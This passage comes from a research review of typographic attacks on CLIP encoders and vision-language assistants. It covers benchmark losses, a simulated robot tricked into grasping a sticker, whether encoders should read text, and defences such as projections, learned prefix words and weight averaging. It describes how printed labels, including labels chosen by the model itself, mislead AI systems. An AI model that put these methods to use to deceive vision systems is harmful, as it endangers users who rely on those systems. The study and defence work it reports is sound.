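| GPT-4o (August 2024) | assistant | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that computer-printed words can stand in for handwriting in research. That holds for the assistants, but tests with printed words exaggerate the danger for bare encoders. Among encoders that scored above 90% with the blank note, the printed word succeeded where the handwritten one failed on an average of 154 photographs, and the reverse happened on 18.

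The mean loss of 26 points, however, understates the problem for models that read well. Westerhoff and colleagues' full results include thirteen encoders trained on 128 million examples or fewer, none of which lost more than a point to the handwriting. Without these thirteen, the mean loss is about 30 points. Judging by the runs of Park and colleagues, they probably did not train long enough to learn to read. They also give a rough idea of what removing that ability would achieve, although most of them named the object poorly even with the blank note, scoring between 73% and 91%.

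### Why some encoders are easier to mislead

Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared copies of the ViT-B/16 network that the OpenCLIP project had trained on different datasets. With the handwritten notes, the copy trained on a large unfiltered web pool scored 88.7%. The copy trained on the same number of examples, but only on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had selected from that pool, scored 71.2%. The larger ViT-L/14 network showed a similar gap, 74.7% against 57.6%.

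This is better evidence for the feedback loop that Lin and colleagues suspected than their own comparison of OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, because here only the data selection differed. It also means developers face a trade-off, since selecting raw web data by CLIP score makes a model more accurate on clean pictures but easier to mislead.

Smaller patches generally went with larger losses. Westerhoff and colleagues show this for six networks trained on LAION-2B, but those networks also differ in size. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are easier to compare because they differ mainly in patch width. The full results include both for six training sets, and in five of them the version with smaller patches did worse on the handwritten notes, by 6 to 21 points. LAION-400M was the exception. Smaller patches probably make handwriting easier to resolve. The number of parameters had no visible relation to an encoder's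 losses.

Average accuracy across all 99 encoders also fell steadily as the note took up more of the picture. A small label in a wide shot is therefore less dangerous than the close-ups used in most demonstrations.

SigLIP models resisted the notes better than CLIP models. Google's SigLIP encoders scored between 81% and 90%, and two of the highest scores belonged to multilingual versions. Google trained these encoders on its own data, so their scores do not show that SigLIP's loss was responsible. Westerhoff and colleagues therefore compared SigLIP and CLIP models that one developer had trained on the same data, and found averages of 75.8% for SigLIP and 69.0% for CLIP. These averages cover only two pairs of models, and nearly all of the advantage came from the larger pair. The smaller SigLIP model scored 77.7% and its CLIP counterpart 76.7%. This is weak evidence that the loss itself protects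 a model.

### Assistants since 2024

The language model in an assistant might notice when a note does not match an object, but in early tests it often did not. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, printed a randomly chosen wrong answer on each of 1,570 pictures and asked multiple-choice questions about objects, colours, counts and everyday knowledge. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 fell from 87.3% to 45.2%, and that of InstructBLIP from 88.0% to 60.9%. Asking LLaVA-1.5 to describe the picture in detail before answering reduced its loss from about 42 points to 18, and the best prompts reduced it to 14.

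Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, asked harder questions, such as which breed of dog or model of car a photograph showed. They printed the misleading text in white margins added to the photograph, so it covered nothing. A random wrong label reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4V only from 72.7% to 66.0%, but accuracy fell to 31.8% when GPT-4V itself had proposed the most confusing label and a sentence to support it. A model that does well against random labels may therefore still be vulnerable to well-chosen ones. MiniGPT-4, the worst of the four assistants tested at reading text, lost only about 5 points, but it started at 27.7%, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

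By the time of SCAM the largest assistants did much better. GPT-4o lost under 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8. The LLaVA models all use the OpenAI encoder that scored 33.9% on its own, but they scored between 40% and 58% with language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and 84.9% with one of 34 billion. This suggests that the encoder's output still contained good evidence of the object, which the larger language model used better. Size was not the only factor, though, since a Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored only 71.0%.

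Replacing the encoder with a more resistant one may not make an assistant more resistant. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 around an encoder that had scored 74.8% on the handwritten notes on its own. The new assistant scored 45.5%, against 54.7% for the original. It also did worse with the blank notes, at 89.7% against 97.2%. They tried only one small language model and did no tuning, so the swap may have failed for reasons unrelated to reading. Adding the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question did not help either. The assistant had to answer with only a letter, so it could not give the kind of description that had helped in the tests by Cheng and colleagues.

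Smaller assistants remain easy to mislead. Lu and colleagues (2026) tested two, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found that they lost about 32 points on a mixture of SCAM and two collections of more elaborate attacks. The advantage of larger models may also depend on the task. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3.5 models tended to be misled more often than smaller ones when judging whether pictures were AI-generated.

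### A robot that picked up the sticker

*Not What You Asked For* tested whether a wrong label, harmless in a benchmark, could lead to a physical mistake. A simulated robot had to find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up and move it to a given place. An object detector outlined the things in view, and CLIP compared each outlined region with the name of the target. When the similarity exceeded 0.28, the robot treated that thing as its target and marked it on a map of the home.

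Even without stickers, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 trials, and in 49 more it did everything correctly except the final placement. The researchers tested the attack on only these 59 trials, so that they could attribute any new mistake to it. In each, they put a sticker with the target object's name on a surface closer to the robot's starting point than the object itself, where the robot would see it first.

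The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 trials (67.8%). It picked up the sticker in 37 of these and a knife in the other three, because the sticker was partly hidden behind the knife and appeared in the same outlined region. In the remaining 19 trials, the sticker never scored above the threshold, which the researchers attributed to viewing angle and obstruction. Raising the threshold would not have helped, since the real targets scored only 0.28 to 0.30 and a sticker with the same name could score as high.

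These results apply to a system that the researchers partly built. The original robot relied only on the detector, which they say printed words do not mislead, and they added CLIP to imitate robots that identify objects by comparing pictures with text. They also misled EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent that uses CLIP, but it does not pick things up. They did not test robots such as those running OpenVLA, in which one network turns camera images into movements. The simulator also counted a grasp as successful if the robot was close enough, without modelling contact. The 67.8% is therefore the rate for 59 selected trials with well-placed stickers, and gives little indication of how often a robot in a real home would make the mistake.

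The researchers recommend checking a label from several viewpoints, checking it again just before the grasp, and distrusting regions that contain printed text. Since the robot usually targeted the sticker itself, checking again with the same CLIP model would probably give the same answer. Distrusting text seems more useful. None of these measures requires an encoder that cannot read.

### Which systems the argument covers

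The benchmarks overstate the danger in ordinary use. In SCAM, every note is false, and the word on it is always one of the two answers the model can choose from. Most labels on real shelves are true, and people also read the label to find out whether a jar holds salt or sugar, but they would not call a clock a taxi because of a note beside it.

The choice of labels also accounts for part of the measured loss. When Cheng and colleagues gave CLIP extra labels, such as "an image of a cat with the word dog written on it", accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 30% with a smaller CLIP model and 58% with a larger one. A deployed system could offer such labels only if the written word were already known.

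The benchmarks also understate the risk because SCAM's words have nothing to do with the objects, whereas an attacker can choose a plausible one. Wang and colleagues tried 579 one-word labels on tens of thousands of ImageNet photographs and found that the success rate varied greatly from word to word and was higher when CLIP already rated the word as similar to the picture. They also found that a misled model sometimes picked a class that was neither the true one nor the written one, so leaving likely attack words off the list of labels would not fully protect it.

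SCAM also has no questions about what a note says, so an encoder that could not read at all would lose nothing on it. A high score is therefore a good sign only for systems that don't need to read text, which is why RIO-Bench, a later benchmark, includes questions that require reading as well as questions where the text should be ignored. Wang and colleagues list four uses of CLIP that researchers have tried, and the security argument is stronger for some than for others. Detecting unknown objects on a road rarely depends on words, and a misleading word could be dangerous. Detecting hateful posts or fake news often depends on words, because the same photograph can be harmless with one caption and abusive with another. An encoder used to detect illegal outdoor advertising would lose much of its evidence if it could not read.

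The argument is strongest for classifiers that never need to read, such as one that judges from photographs of skin whether a mole is a melanoma. Words in such a picture don't bear on the diagnosis, so the system would lose nothing by ignoring them. Even here, an alternative is to cover the text before the encoder receives the picture. This can work well, as most encoders named the object correctly in over 97% of SCAM's blank-note photographs. But Westerhoff and colleagues knew where each note was, and an automatic text detector would miss some. An encoder that cannot read would still be protected when the detector failed.

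Wang and colleagues point out that a service built on CLIP cannot simply reject every picture that contains writing, because the text in pictures matters to many applications. Removing the ability to read from a general-purpose encoder would create the same problem, since some users will need the text. The security risk is therefore a reason to offer a separate encoder that cannot read, for tasks that never involve text, but a much weaker reason to remove reading from the general-purpose encoder.

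## The case for keeping it for documents, signs and assistants

Most people who build on a general-purpose encoder cannot guarantee that their pictures will contain no text. Shoppers photograph labels, accountants upload receipts, and a blind person may point a phone at a bus stop to find out which buses stop there. The words in such pictures provide information that nothing else does. Vision-language assistants are a further reason to keep the ability to read, because their language model receives a picture only through the encoder's output. These are strong reasons to have an encoder that reads, but weaker reasons to keep the particular kind of reading that CLIP learned from web captions.

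### What goes missing without the words

Almost all the important information on a scanned invoice is text. Two invoices from the same firm have the same layout and differ only in the date, the customer and the amounts, so an encoder that cannot read would give them nearly the same vector. Any good encoder can register that one bar in a chart is twice as tall as another, but only the axis label shows whether the bars measure rainfall or debt.

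Road signs vary in how much they depend on text. A stop sign has its own shape and colour, so a driver can recognise one abroad without knowing the language. Speed-limit signs within one country usually differ only in their digits, and direction signs are nearly all text. Shop fronts are often even harder to identify without reading, since the name over the door may be the only thing that distinguishes an optician from the jeweller beside it.

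Some logos are only the brand's name in a particular style of lettering. A network can learn a famous one as a shape, much as people who read no Arabic recognise the Arabic Coca-Cola logo. That works for brands that appear often in training, but to recognise a new bakery's van the network has to read the letters. Deleting every picture with text from the training data makes both shape recognition and reading harder, because it also deletes most pictures of such logos. Lin and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in BLIP, which scored 24 points lower on TextCaps retrieval when pre-trained without pictures containing text.

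### Why the language model cannot fill the gap

In an assistant, the encoder turns a picture x into patch tokens z = E(x). A small network called a projector converts these into the form that the language model accepts, and the language model then computes

p(answer | z, question)

The picture x does not appear in this expression. If receipts for 1,380 euros and 1,880 euros produced the same z, the assistant would give the same answer for both, however capable its language model was.

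Encoders more often blur a character than erase it, and the language model then predicts it from the surrounding words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MonkeyOCRv2* by giving several document-reading models ordinary passages and passages with the characters shuffled, where context is little help, at decreasing resolutions. For PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a compact document model, accuracy was 3.6 points lower on shuffled text than on ordinary text at a resolution of 1,288, and 31.0 points lower at 448. They warn that some of the gap may arise because shuffled text is unlike anything the models trained on. But the gap widened as resolution fell, which suggests that the model was relying on context for characters it could no longer make out. Context is often enough to recover an ordinary sentence, but not an account number, because the surrounding text doesn't predict its digits.

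For CLIP, reading means giving a picture of a word an embedding near that of the typed word. It is enough for an assistant that the patch tokens preserve the strokes in a form that the language model can learn to decode during its own training. An encoder might do this without having learned to connect the strokes with a word.

The form matters as well as the information. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe an encoder whose tokens a separate network can turn back into a picture. For one book cover the restored picture was illegible, yet the assistant named the author correctly. For another the restored title was clear, and the assistant got the answer wrong. (It may have known the first book by its design.)

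### Comparisons that change only the encoder

If assistants depend on their encoder in this way, replacing only the encoder should change how well they read. *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind, comparing CLIP with DINO, which trains on pictures without captions by teaching a network to produce similar outputs for different views of the same picture. Both encoders used the same ViT-B/16 architecture and trained for 20 passes over the same 10 million web pictures, 224 pixels wide. They were about equally good at ordinary recognition. A simple classifier reached 65.8% on ImageNet using CLIP's vectors and 66.4% using DINO's.

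The researchers then built a LLaVA-1.5 assistant around each encoder and asked both assistants multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets.

| Kind of question | With CLIP | With DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Words on book covers and in photographs | 47.5 | 40.0 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 |
| General questions about pictures | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 |

The only large gap is the 7.5 points on text in photographs. CLIP may well have done better with more training. It trained on 200 million examples (20 passes over 10 million pictures), which is roughly where Park and colleagues saw the ability to read begin, so it had probably only just learned to read.

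The tie on documents and charts is weak evidence that captions make no difference there. An 80-character line of print scaled to 224 pixels wide has fewer than three pixels of width per character, so neither encoder received much legible text. Both encoders also answered only a third of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which is not far above guessing.

### How much of the difference is resolution

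Newer encoders often take larger images than the original CLIP, so a better reading score may come from better training or from more pixels. The comparison by Yang and colleagues, from October 2026, makes it possible to separate the two. They paired each of 70 frozen encoders (whose weights stay fixed) with each of three small language models, and trained all 210 assistants with the same recipe. The table gives scores averaged over the three language models. DocVQA is a test of answering questions about scanned documents.

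| Encoder | Picture width in pixels | Patch tokens | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 224 | 256 | 30.1 | 13.3 |
| SigLIP 2, So400m/14 | 224 | 256 | 36.5 | 15.1 |
| SigLIP 2, So400m/14 | 384 | 729 | 45.3 | 23.0 |
| SigLIP 2, So400m/16 | 512 | 1,024 | 45.2 | 23.9 |

SigLIP 2 at 384 pixels beat the original CLIP by 15 points on TextVQA and by about 10 on DocVQA. At equal resolution, it led by 6 points on TextVQA and less than 2 on DocVQA. The other 9 and 8 points came from the larger images. The SigLIP 2 network is also somewhat larger, so even this smaller lead does not come purely from better training.

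The table shows averages because single results can be misleading. A SigLIP 2 encoder at 512 pixels scored 45.5 on TextVQA with one language model and 12.1 with another.

More pixels help only if training has taught the encoder to preserve text. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's DINOv2 on pictures 518 pixels wide. An assistant built on it averaged 21.2 on four tests of reading and charts, about the same as assistants built on encoders trained only on ImageNet photographs. One built on SigLIP 2 averaged 42.1 with pictures 224 pixels wide and 58.4 at 384. Meta had selected DINOv2's training pictures to resemble those in standard vision tests, which contain little writing.

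### Learning to read without captions

The weak results of DINO and DINOv2 could mean that an encoder needs captions to learn to read, or only that these encoders were trained on the wrong pictures. To separate the two explanations, Fan and colleagues took 2 billion pictures from the MetaCLIP dataset. They trained CLIP models on the pictures with their captions, and used the DINOv2 method to train other networks, called Web-DINO, on the pictures alone.

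Researchers tested an encoder by freezing it and connecting it to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Using questions about pictures, they trained the connecting layers first, then those layers and the language model together. The finished assistant answered 16 sets of questions in four groups, one of which covers reading and charts (ChartQA, OCRBench, TextVQA and DocVQA).

They suspected that web pictures help because so many contain text, and tested this by filtering the data with SmolVLM2, a small assistant that answered a yes-or-no question about every picture. One filter kept pictures containing any readable text, and 50.3% passed. A stricter filter kept pictures containing charts, tables or documents with readable text, and only 1.3% passed, or about 26 million pictures. Every network in the table has 2 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion examples, so the network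 trained on those 26 million pictures saw each one about 77 times.

| Training | All 16 tests | General | Knowledge | Visual detail | Reading and charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all pictures with captions | 53.0 | 72.2 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO, all pictures | 50.8 | 72.8 | 47.1 | 56.4 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, pictures with any text (50.3%) | 53.4 | 73.0 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents (1.3%) | 53.7 | 70.7 | 47.3 | 56.2 | 40.4 |

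When trained on all the images, Web-DINO scored more than 9 points below CLIP on reading and charts. When trained only on the images that passed the strictest filter, it scored 4.3 points above CLIP, even though it was trained without captions.

Web-DINO's lead over CLIP comes mostly from ChartQA, where it scored 47.5 against CLIP's 32.8. It also led on DocVQA, by 32.0 to 26.0. The two were level on TextVQA, and CLIP was ahead by 32.9 to 29.4 on OCRBench, a mixed set of reading tasks. Web-DINO's gains match its filter, which had selected images of charts and documents. The lead also depended on network size. With 1 billion parameters, the strictly filtered Web-DINO averaged 34.5 on the four tests, below CLIP's 36.5.

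The experiment also lacks a CLIP model trained on the filtered pictures. Such a model might have improved just as much, so the result does not show that captions are useless for learning to read.

Web-DINO trained without captions, so it could not have learned CLIP's shortcut of matching pictures to captions by their spelling, yet an assistant could read text from its tokens. The shortcut and the capability therefore have separable causes. The shortcut comes from pairing pictures with captions that quote the text in them, while an encoder can acquire the capability without captions, given enough pictures of text and a large enough network. A developer could in principle keep the text-rich pictures and change only how training uses them.

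Language played some part in Web-DINO's success. An assistant trained on text chose the pictures, and Llama 3 learned to turn the tokens into words by training on question sets that include reading tasks. The result also doesn't show whether Web-DINO resists typographic attacks, because none of the 16 tests includes a misleading label. An assistant that can read a note through Web-DINO's tokens could still believe what the note says.

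An image encoder can also learn to read better from unfiltered pictures if it trains on enough examples. A Web-DINO network with 7 billion parameters, trained this way, averaged 31.4 on reading and charts after 2 billion examples and 39.4 after 8 billion, while a CLIP model of the same size scored 35.3 after 2 billion. The Web-DINO network's reading scores kept improving throughout, while its scores on the other three groups of questions levelled off after 2 to 4 billion examples.

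### What the text-rich data cost on other tasks

At 2 billion parameters, the strictest filter seems to do little harm. It removed 98.7% of the pictures, yet scores fell by only 2.1 points on general questions and 0.2 on visual detail compared with training on all of them. However, the general tests may not be very sensitive to the choice of encoder. Scores on them ranged only from about 65 to 77 across all the encoders that Fan and colleagues tested, so a 2-point fall is roughly a sixth of that range.

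Filtering did much more harm to a network half the size, with 1 billion parameters. The strictest filter lowered its score on general questions from 71.1 to 66.5 and on visual detail from 55.6 to 51.2. The largest drop, from 37.3 to 21.3, was on MMVP, a test built from pairs of pictures that CLIP tends to confuse. Cao and colleagues likewise found that their larger CLIP network was less sensitive to the mixture of pictures.

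The milder filter seems to be the better choice. Keeping the half of the pictures that contained some text raised the score on reading and charts by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and lowered the score on visual detail by 0.8 points. The apparent gain of 4.6 points on knowledge is doubtful, because nearly all of it comes from a score of 31.4 on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures. That score may be a copying mistake, since it is the same as this model's score on ChartQA, and the other five Web-DINO models in the comparison scored between 12 and 18 on MathVista.

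All these losses were measured in an assistant's answers, where the language model can hide some of the encoder's weaknesses, and more direct tests are less reassuring. As training of the unfiltered 7-billion-parameter network went from 2 billion to 8 billion examples, its reading improved, but its score for outlining the objects in a scene with a simple classifier fell from 49.1 to 42.1, and its errors in judging distance grew by almost a third. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly. Long training may cause this decline for reasons unrelated to text, but the decline is still a reason to check such abilities before concluding that text-rich data does little harm.

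### CLIP is a poor reader by current standards

An opponent can accept all of this and still object that it does not defend CLIP's ability to read text, which is a weak by-product of web captions. The comparison in *MonkeyOCRv2* supports this objection. Liu, Li and colleagues connected several frozen encoders to the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model, trained each resulting assistant on the same data, and tested it on eight sets of questions about documents, tables, charts and other text.

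| Encoder | What its training rewards | Average of 8 tests | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | restoring hidden parts of scanned documents | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| CLIP-B | matching pictures with captions | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| DINOv3-B | similar outputs for views of one picture | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| SigLIP 2-B | matching captions, with additional objectives | 24.9 | 27.0 |
| SAM-B | outlining objects | 25.2 | 37.8 |
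| OpenVision-B | matching captions and generating text | 44.0 | 63.3 |
| MonkeyOCRv2-B | transcribing and redrawing documents | 57.2 | 79.3 |

CLIP-B did no better than DINOv3-B, which was trained without captions. If this is the reading ability that critics want to remove, its removal would have little effect on document systems.

The table exaggerates CLIP's weakness, though, because each encoder received pictures at its own usual size. OpenAI's CLIP-B networks take pictures 224 pixels wide, about 50,000 pixels in total, while MonkeyOCRv2 trained on pictures of up to a million pixels. Picture size can matter a lot, since SAM-B, which learned to outline objects and had no training in words, beat CLIP-B by 9 points with pictures 1,024 pixels wide. The makers of MonkeyOCRv2 also ran the comparison, on the kind of picture their encoder was built for.

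Resolution is unlikely to explain everything, since the encoders at the top of the table also differ from CLIP in training. MonkeyOCRv2 learned from 113 million pictures in 17 languages, of which 8 million were full pages and 105 million were smaller pieces such as text blocks, tables and formulas. During training, its tokens fed two temporary networks, one that transcribed the text in the picture and one that redrew the picture. In a smaller version of the encoder, transcription alone gave an average of 50.7. Adding the redrawing raised that to 51.7, and also rewarding accurate edges and strokes raised it to 55.9. Most of the ability thus came from transcription, which trains the encoder to capture the printed words.

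DiT's result is a reason not to generalise too far from Web-DINO's. DiT also learned from pictures alone, 42 million scanned documents, but it was the worst encoder in the test. However, it has only 86 million parameters, compared with Web-DINO's 2 billion, and it learned by a different method. Pictures of text can evidently teach an encoder to preserve writing, but whether they do depends on the kind of training and the size of the network.

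CLIP's accidental ability to read helps more with short words in ordinary photographs than with documents. In Yang and colleagues' assistants, the original CLIP averaged 30.1 on TextVQA, while a DINOv2 network of the same size and patch width averaged 9.9. The two encoders were trained on different pictures, so not all of that gap is due to reading. But it is far larger than the gap on DocVQA, where CLIP scored 13.3 and DINOv2 8.1. A developer who removed the ability to read would notice the loss on signs, labels and shop names.

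Developers who want more than this add the ability on purpose. VideoLLaMA 3, Alibaba's assistant for images and video, starts from a SigLIP encoder. In *VideoLLaMA 3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained that encoder further while keeping the language model fixed. They used 11.84 million ordinary scenes, 0.93 million scenes with text and 2.80 million documents, so about a quarter of the images were included for their text. Each document's caption was its own text in reading order. Captions for scenes with text combined a short description with the words in the picture, which trained the encoder to represent both.

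Later training can teach an encoder to read, which weakens the argument for keeping the ability that CLIP acquires by accident. It also weakens the argument for removing that ability. If developers restore it to build an assistant, filtering the original training data to prevent it protects only the systems that use the encoder unchanged.

### A separate reader beside an encoder that does not read

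Another option is the separate OCR module that Cao and colleagues favour. The image encoder would describe the scene, the OCR module would transcribe the words, and the language model would receive both.

Text readers have become good and small enough to make this practical. Liu, Li and colleagues built one by combining their smaller encoder, which has 28 million parameters, with a language model of 0.6 billion. It works in three steps:

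1. It finds the blocks of text, tables and formulas on a page and predicts the order in which to read them.
2. It cuts out each block and transcribes it separately.
3. It puts the transcripts together in the predicted order.

On MDPBench, a test of printed and photographed documents in 17 languages, this reader scored 82.5, above GPT-5.2 (68.6) and below Gemini 3 Pro (86.4). MDPBench comes from the same line of research as the reader, and several other specialised document models did better on a second benchmark, OmniDocBench. Still, a system can get strong transcription for little extra computation, and a developer can switch the reader off for tasks that never need it. The language model also receives the transcript marked as text from the picture, whereas an ordinary encoder mixes the words into its description of the scene.

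A transcript from a separate text reader contains the words but leaves out much of what they were attached to. On a supermarket shelf with a price under each product, the language model can try to match prices with products if the text reader also reports where each price is, but it has to line up coordinates from one network with tokens from another. When a shop has crossed out the old price, a plain transcript may list both prices as equally valid. On a chart, a legend is useless unless the system connects the word "exports" with the blue line. An encoder that processes text and the rest of the image together can represent these connections in the same tokens.

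Other combinations of image and text can be handled well by separate systems. For a hateful meme, the encoder can represent the photograph, a text reader can transcribe the sentence, and a language model can combine the two. This works when the meaning depends only on the words being somewhere in the picture, not on their exact place and appearance.

A separate reader can also introduce mistakes that the rest of the system cannot catch. CHAOS-Bench, a test used by Liu, Li and colleagues, changes one letter in two or three words on each page and measures the share of altered words that a model reproduces faithfully. The larger MonkeyOCRv2 reader reproduced 17.9% and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 reproduced 6.0%. In many of the failures, the reader presumably corrected the altered word silently to a real one. If a counterfeit parcel label says "Amazom" and the reader writes "Amazon", a language model that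 gets only the transcript and a description of the parcel cannot detect the misspelling. An encoder that preserved the letters would give the model a chance to notice it, but that chance may be slim, because the readers that failed this test also work from an encoder's tokens.

Image search often has no language model to combine a transcript of the text in a picture with the picture's embedding. CLIP can compare the query "a green van with 'Fresh Fish' on the side" with a picture in a single step. With a separate reader, the service would have to search its transcripts for the words and its embeddings for the van, then decide how to weigh the two results. A single encoder that reads text keeps the search simple for street photographs, where a query may mention both a sign and its surroundings. For archives of scanned letters, where people search almost entirely for words, searching the transcripts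 would probably work better than CLIP does now.

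## Whether written words can be separated from visual content inside CLIP

If CLIP kept information from printed words separate from visual content, developers could remove the text information without harming object recognition, or keep it and ignore it when a label is false. If the two are thoroughly mixed, every defence against misleading text will somewhat reduce accuracy elsewhere. Since 2022, several groups have tried to separate them in trained CLIP models.

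### How much is mixed

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested whether the image encoder treats a picture of a word like a picture of the thing it names. Without using the text encoder, they rendered each category name as a picture and found the word picture closest to each photograph. It was correct for 15.6% of photographs of 365 kinds of place and 10.6% of ImageNet photographs. Guessing would succeed less than 0.3% of the time, so a picture of the word "playground" does lie near photographs of playgrounds. The link is weak, though, since the same encoder labelled 37.3% of the place photographs and 56.7% of the ImageNet photographs correctly when the names were given as text instead.

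In their other test, they rendered 20,000 English words and 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters as images, and CLIP had to pick the typed version of each from 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 76.4% of the real words and 61.8% of the random strings. CLIP had very probably never seen most of those strings in training, so it must read at least partly by recognising letters and not only whole familiar words.

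Both results fit Park and colleagues' point that the loss never compares two pictures with each other. Training brings a picture of the word "bakery" and a photograph of a bakery closer together only by pulling both towards the typed word, and a nonsense string has no photographs to be brought closer to.

In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) asked whether such models encode a printed word's meaning or mainly the shape of its letters. They built a dataset of word pairs that share a meaning but look different, such as "couch" and "sofa", and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning, such as "desert" and "dessert". For each layer, they measured the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. In the early layers, shape and meaning competed. Later layers distinguished meanings better, but mostly because they distinguished letter shapes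 better. Only the last block of the network clearly separated words by meaning.

This suggests that a printed word stays a pattern of shapes through most of the network, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate written words from visual content. But a misleading label can work without any deeper understanding of the word, because it only has to move the picture's embedding towards that of the typed word.

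### Projections that forget how to spell

One way to remove spelling from an embedding is to find the directions that carry it and delete them. As an invented example, suppose an embedding had three coordinates, one for fruit, one for gadgets and one for the letters of "iPad". The text "apple" is (1, 0, 0), the text "iPad" is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and a picture of an apple with a note reading "iPad" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The picture's cosine is 0.60 with "apple" and 0.64 with "iPad", so CLIP would label it "iPad". Deleting the third coordinate raises the cosine with "apple" to 1 and lowers the cosine with "iPad" to 0.

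Projection fails if the note has also moved the picture along the gadget coordinate. A picture at (0.5, 0.6, 0.62) would still be closer to "iPad" after the letter coordinate was removed. How well a projection works therefore shows how much of the note's effect lies in directions that do not represent objects.

Materzyńska and colleagues learned the directions from data. For each ImageNet photograph they prepared five items:

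- the photograph
- its typed label
- a random word or nonsense string rendered as a picture
- the same string typed
- the photograph with the string printed on it

They computed CLIP's vectors for all five and trained a matrix that turns each vector of 512 numbers into one of 256. Training moved the new vector for the printed-on photograph closer to those for the clean photograph and its label, and away from the one for the string. A further penalty kept the matrix close to orthogonal, so that it dropped some directions without distorting the others. Without that penalty, accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell to 12.9%.

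The "forget to spell" matrix removed almost all of CLIP's ability to read, cutting its success at matching pictures of real words to typed words from 76.3% to 1.4%. Accuracy rose from 33.0% to 40.6% on photographs with a string printed on them, but fell from 56.7% to 50.4% on photographs without added text. On 180 photographs of objects with handwritten notes, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%.

Materzyńska and colleagues also trained the opposite matrix, which keeps spelling and discards the rest. It worked best with 64 dimensions, an eighth of the original. It matched 91.9% of pictures of real words to their typed form, more than CLIP itself, while its accuracy on photographs was 0.2%. A version with 128 dimensions picked the right word out of 1,000 for 67.7% of the cropped photographs of words in IIIT5K, compared with 69.4% for the full embedding. CLIP's ability to read can therefore be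 isolated in a small part of the embedding, but the matrix that removed spelling also removed some of what CLIP uses to recognise objects.

That loss is larger on images outside ImageNet, the dataset used to train the matrix. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, tested the published matrix on ten sets of clean photographs and found that it lowered average accuracy from 61.6% to 49.5%. On photographs of car models, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 40.3%.

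### A learned word in front of the class name

Azuma and Matsui's method leaves both encoders unchanged and alters the text that the user compares with the picture. For example, it adds an invented word before "dog" in "a photo of a dog". This word has no spelling. It is a single vector, like those the text encoder uses for ordinary words, and training finds its values.

For training they took photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and pasted a wrong category name onto a copy of each. The loss has two parts:

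L = L₀ + 3 · KL(p‖q)

L₀ is the usual classification loss on the altered photographs, with the invented word in front of every category name. KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Here p is the set of probabilities CLIP gives the categories for the clean photograph without the invented word, and q is the set with it. The KL term keeps the invented word from changing what category names such as "dog" mean to CLIP. When Azuma and Matsui left this term out, accuracy on clean photographs fell to 55.4%, compared with 60.9% for the full method and 61.6% for plain CLIP.

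The embedding of a photograph of a dog with a "mouse" tag does not change, and it remains close to the embedding of the typed word "mouse". But the phrase with the invented word has a different embedding, which matches photographs of mice better than it matches the printed word. On photographs with real notes attached, average accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5%.

Because the image encoder does not change, it keeps its ability to read. Someone searching for a shop sign can leave the invented word out and get the same results as before. The method also works in other systems that use CLIP's text encoder. Azuma and Matsui added the word to RegionCLIP, which finds and names objects in a picture, without retraining it. When they pasted false words inside every object's outline and gave RegionCLIP the correct outlines, the invented word raised the standard detection score from 25.0 to 41.0. On clean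 pictures, the score stayed at about 65.5. When RegionCLIP had to find the outlines itself, the score on the altered pictures rose less, from 11.0 to 14.4.

Vision-language assistants cannot use this method, because they do not compare a picture with a list of class names from CLIP's text encoder.

### Averaging two sets of weights

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, proposed a general way to improve CLIP on a task it does badly without spoiling the rest. They train a copy of the model on the new task and then average the two models weight by weight:

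θ = (1 − α) · θ(original) + α · θ(trained)

With α = 0.35, a weight that is 0.20 in the original and 0.40 in the trained copy becomes 0.27. Mixing the weights this way raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points on nine tasks that CLIP handled poorly, and kept ImageNet accuracy within one point of the original. The method was also tested against typographic attacks.

Azuma and Matsui applied the same recipe to their altered photographs, with α = 0.35, to compare it with their own method. It did better on words pasted by a computer (49.9% against 44.2%) and worse on real notes (55.0% against 64.5%). Both methods used pasted words for training. The averaged model probably learned to ignore text that looked like its training examples, and handwriting on paper looks different.

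Averaging changes the image encoder, so anyone who uses it has to recompute the embeddings of all their stored pictures. For a search service with billions of pictures, this could be a reason to prefer the invented word.

### Comparing a picture with its mirror image

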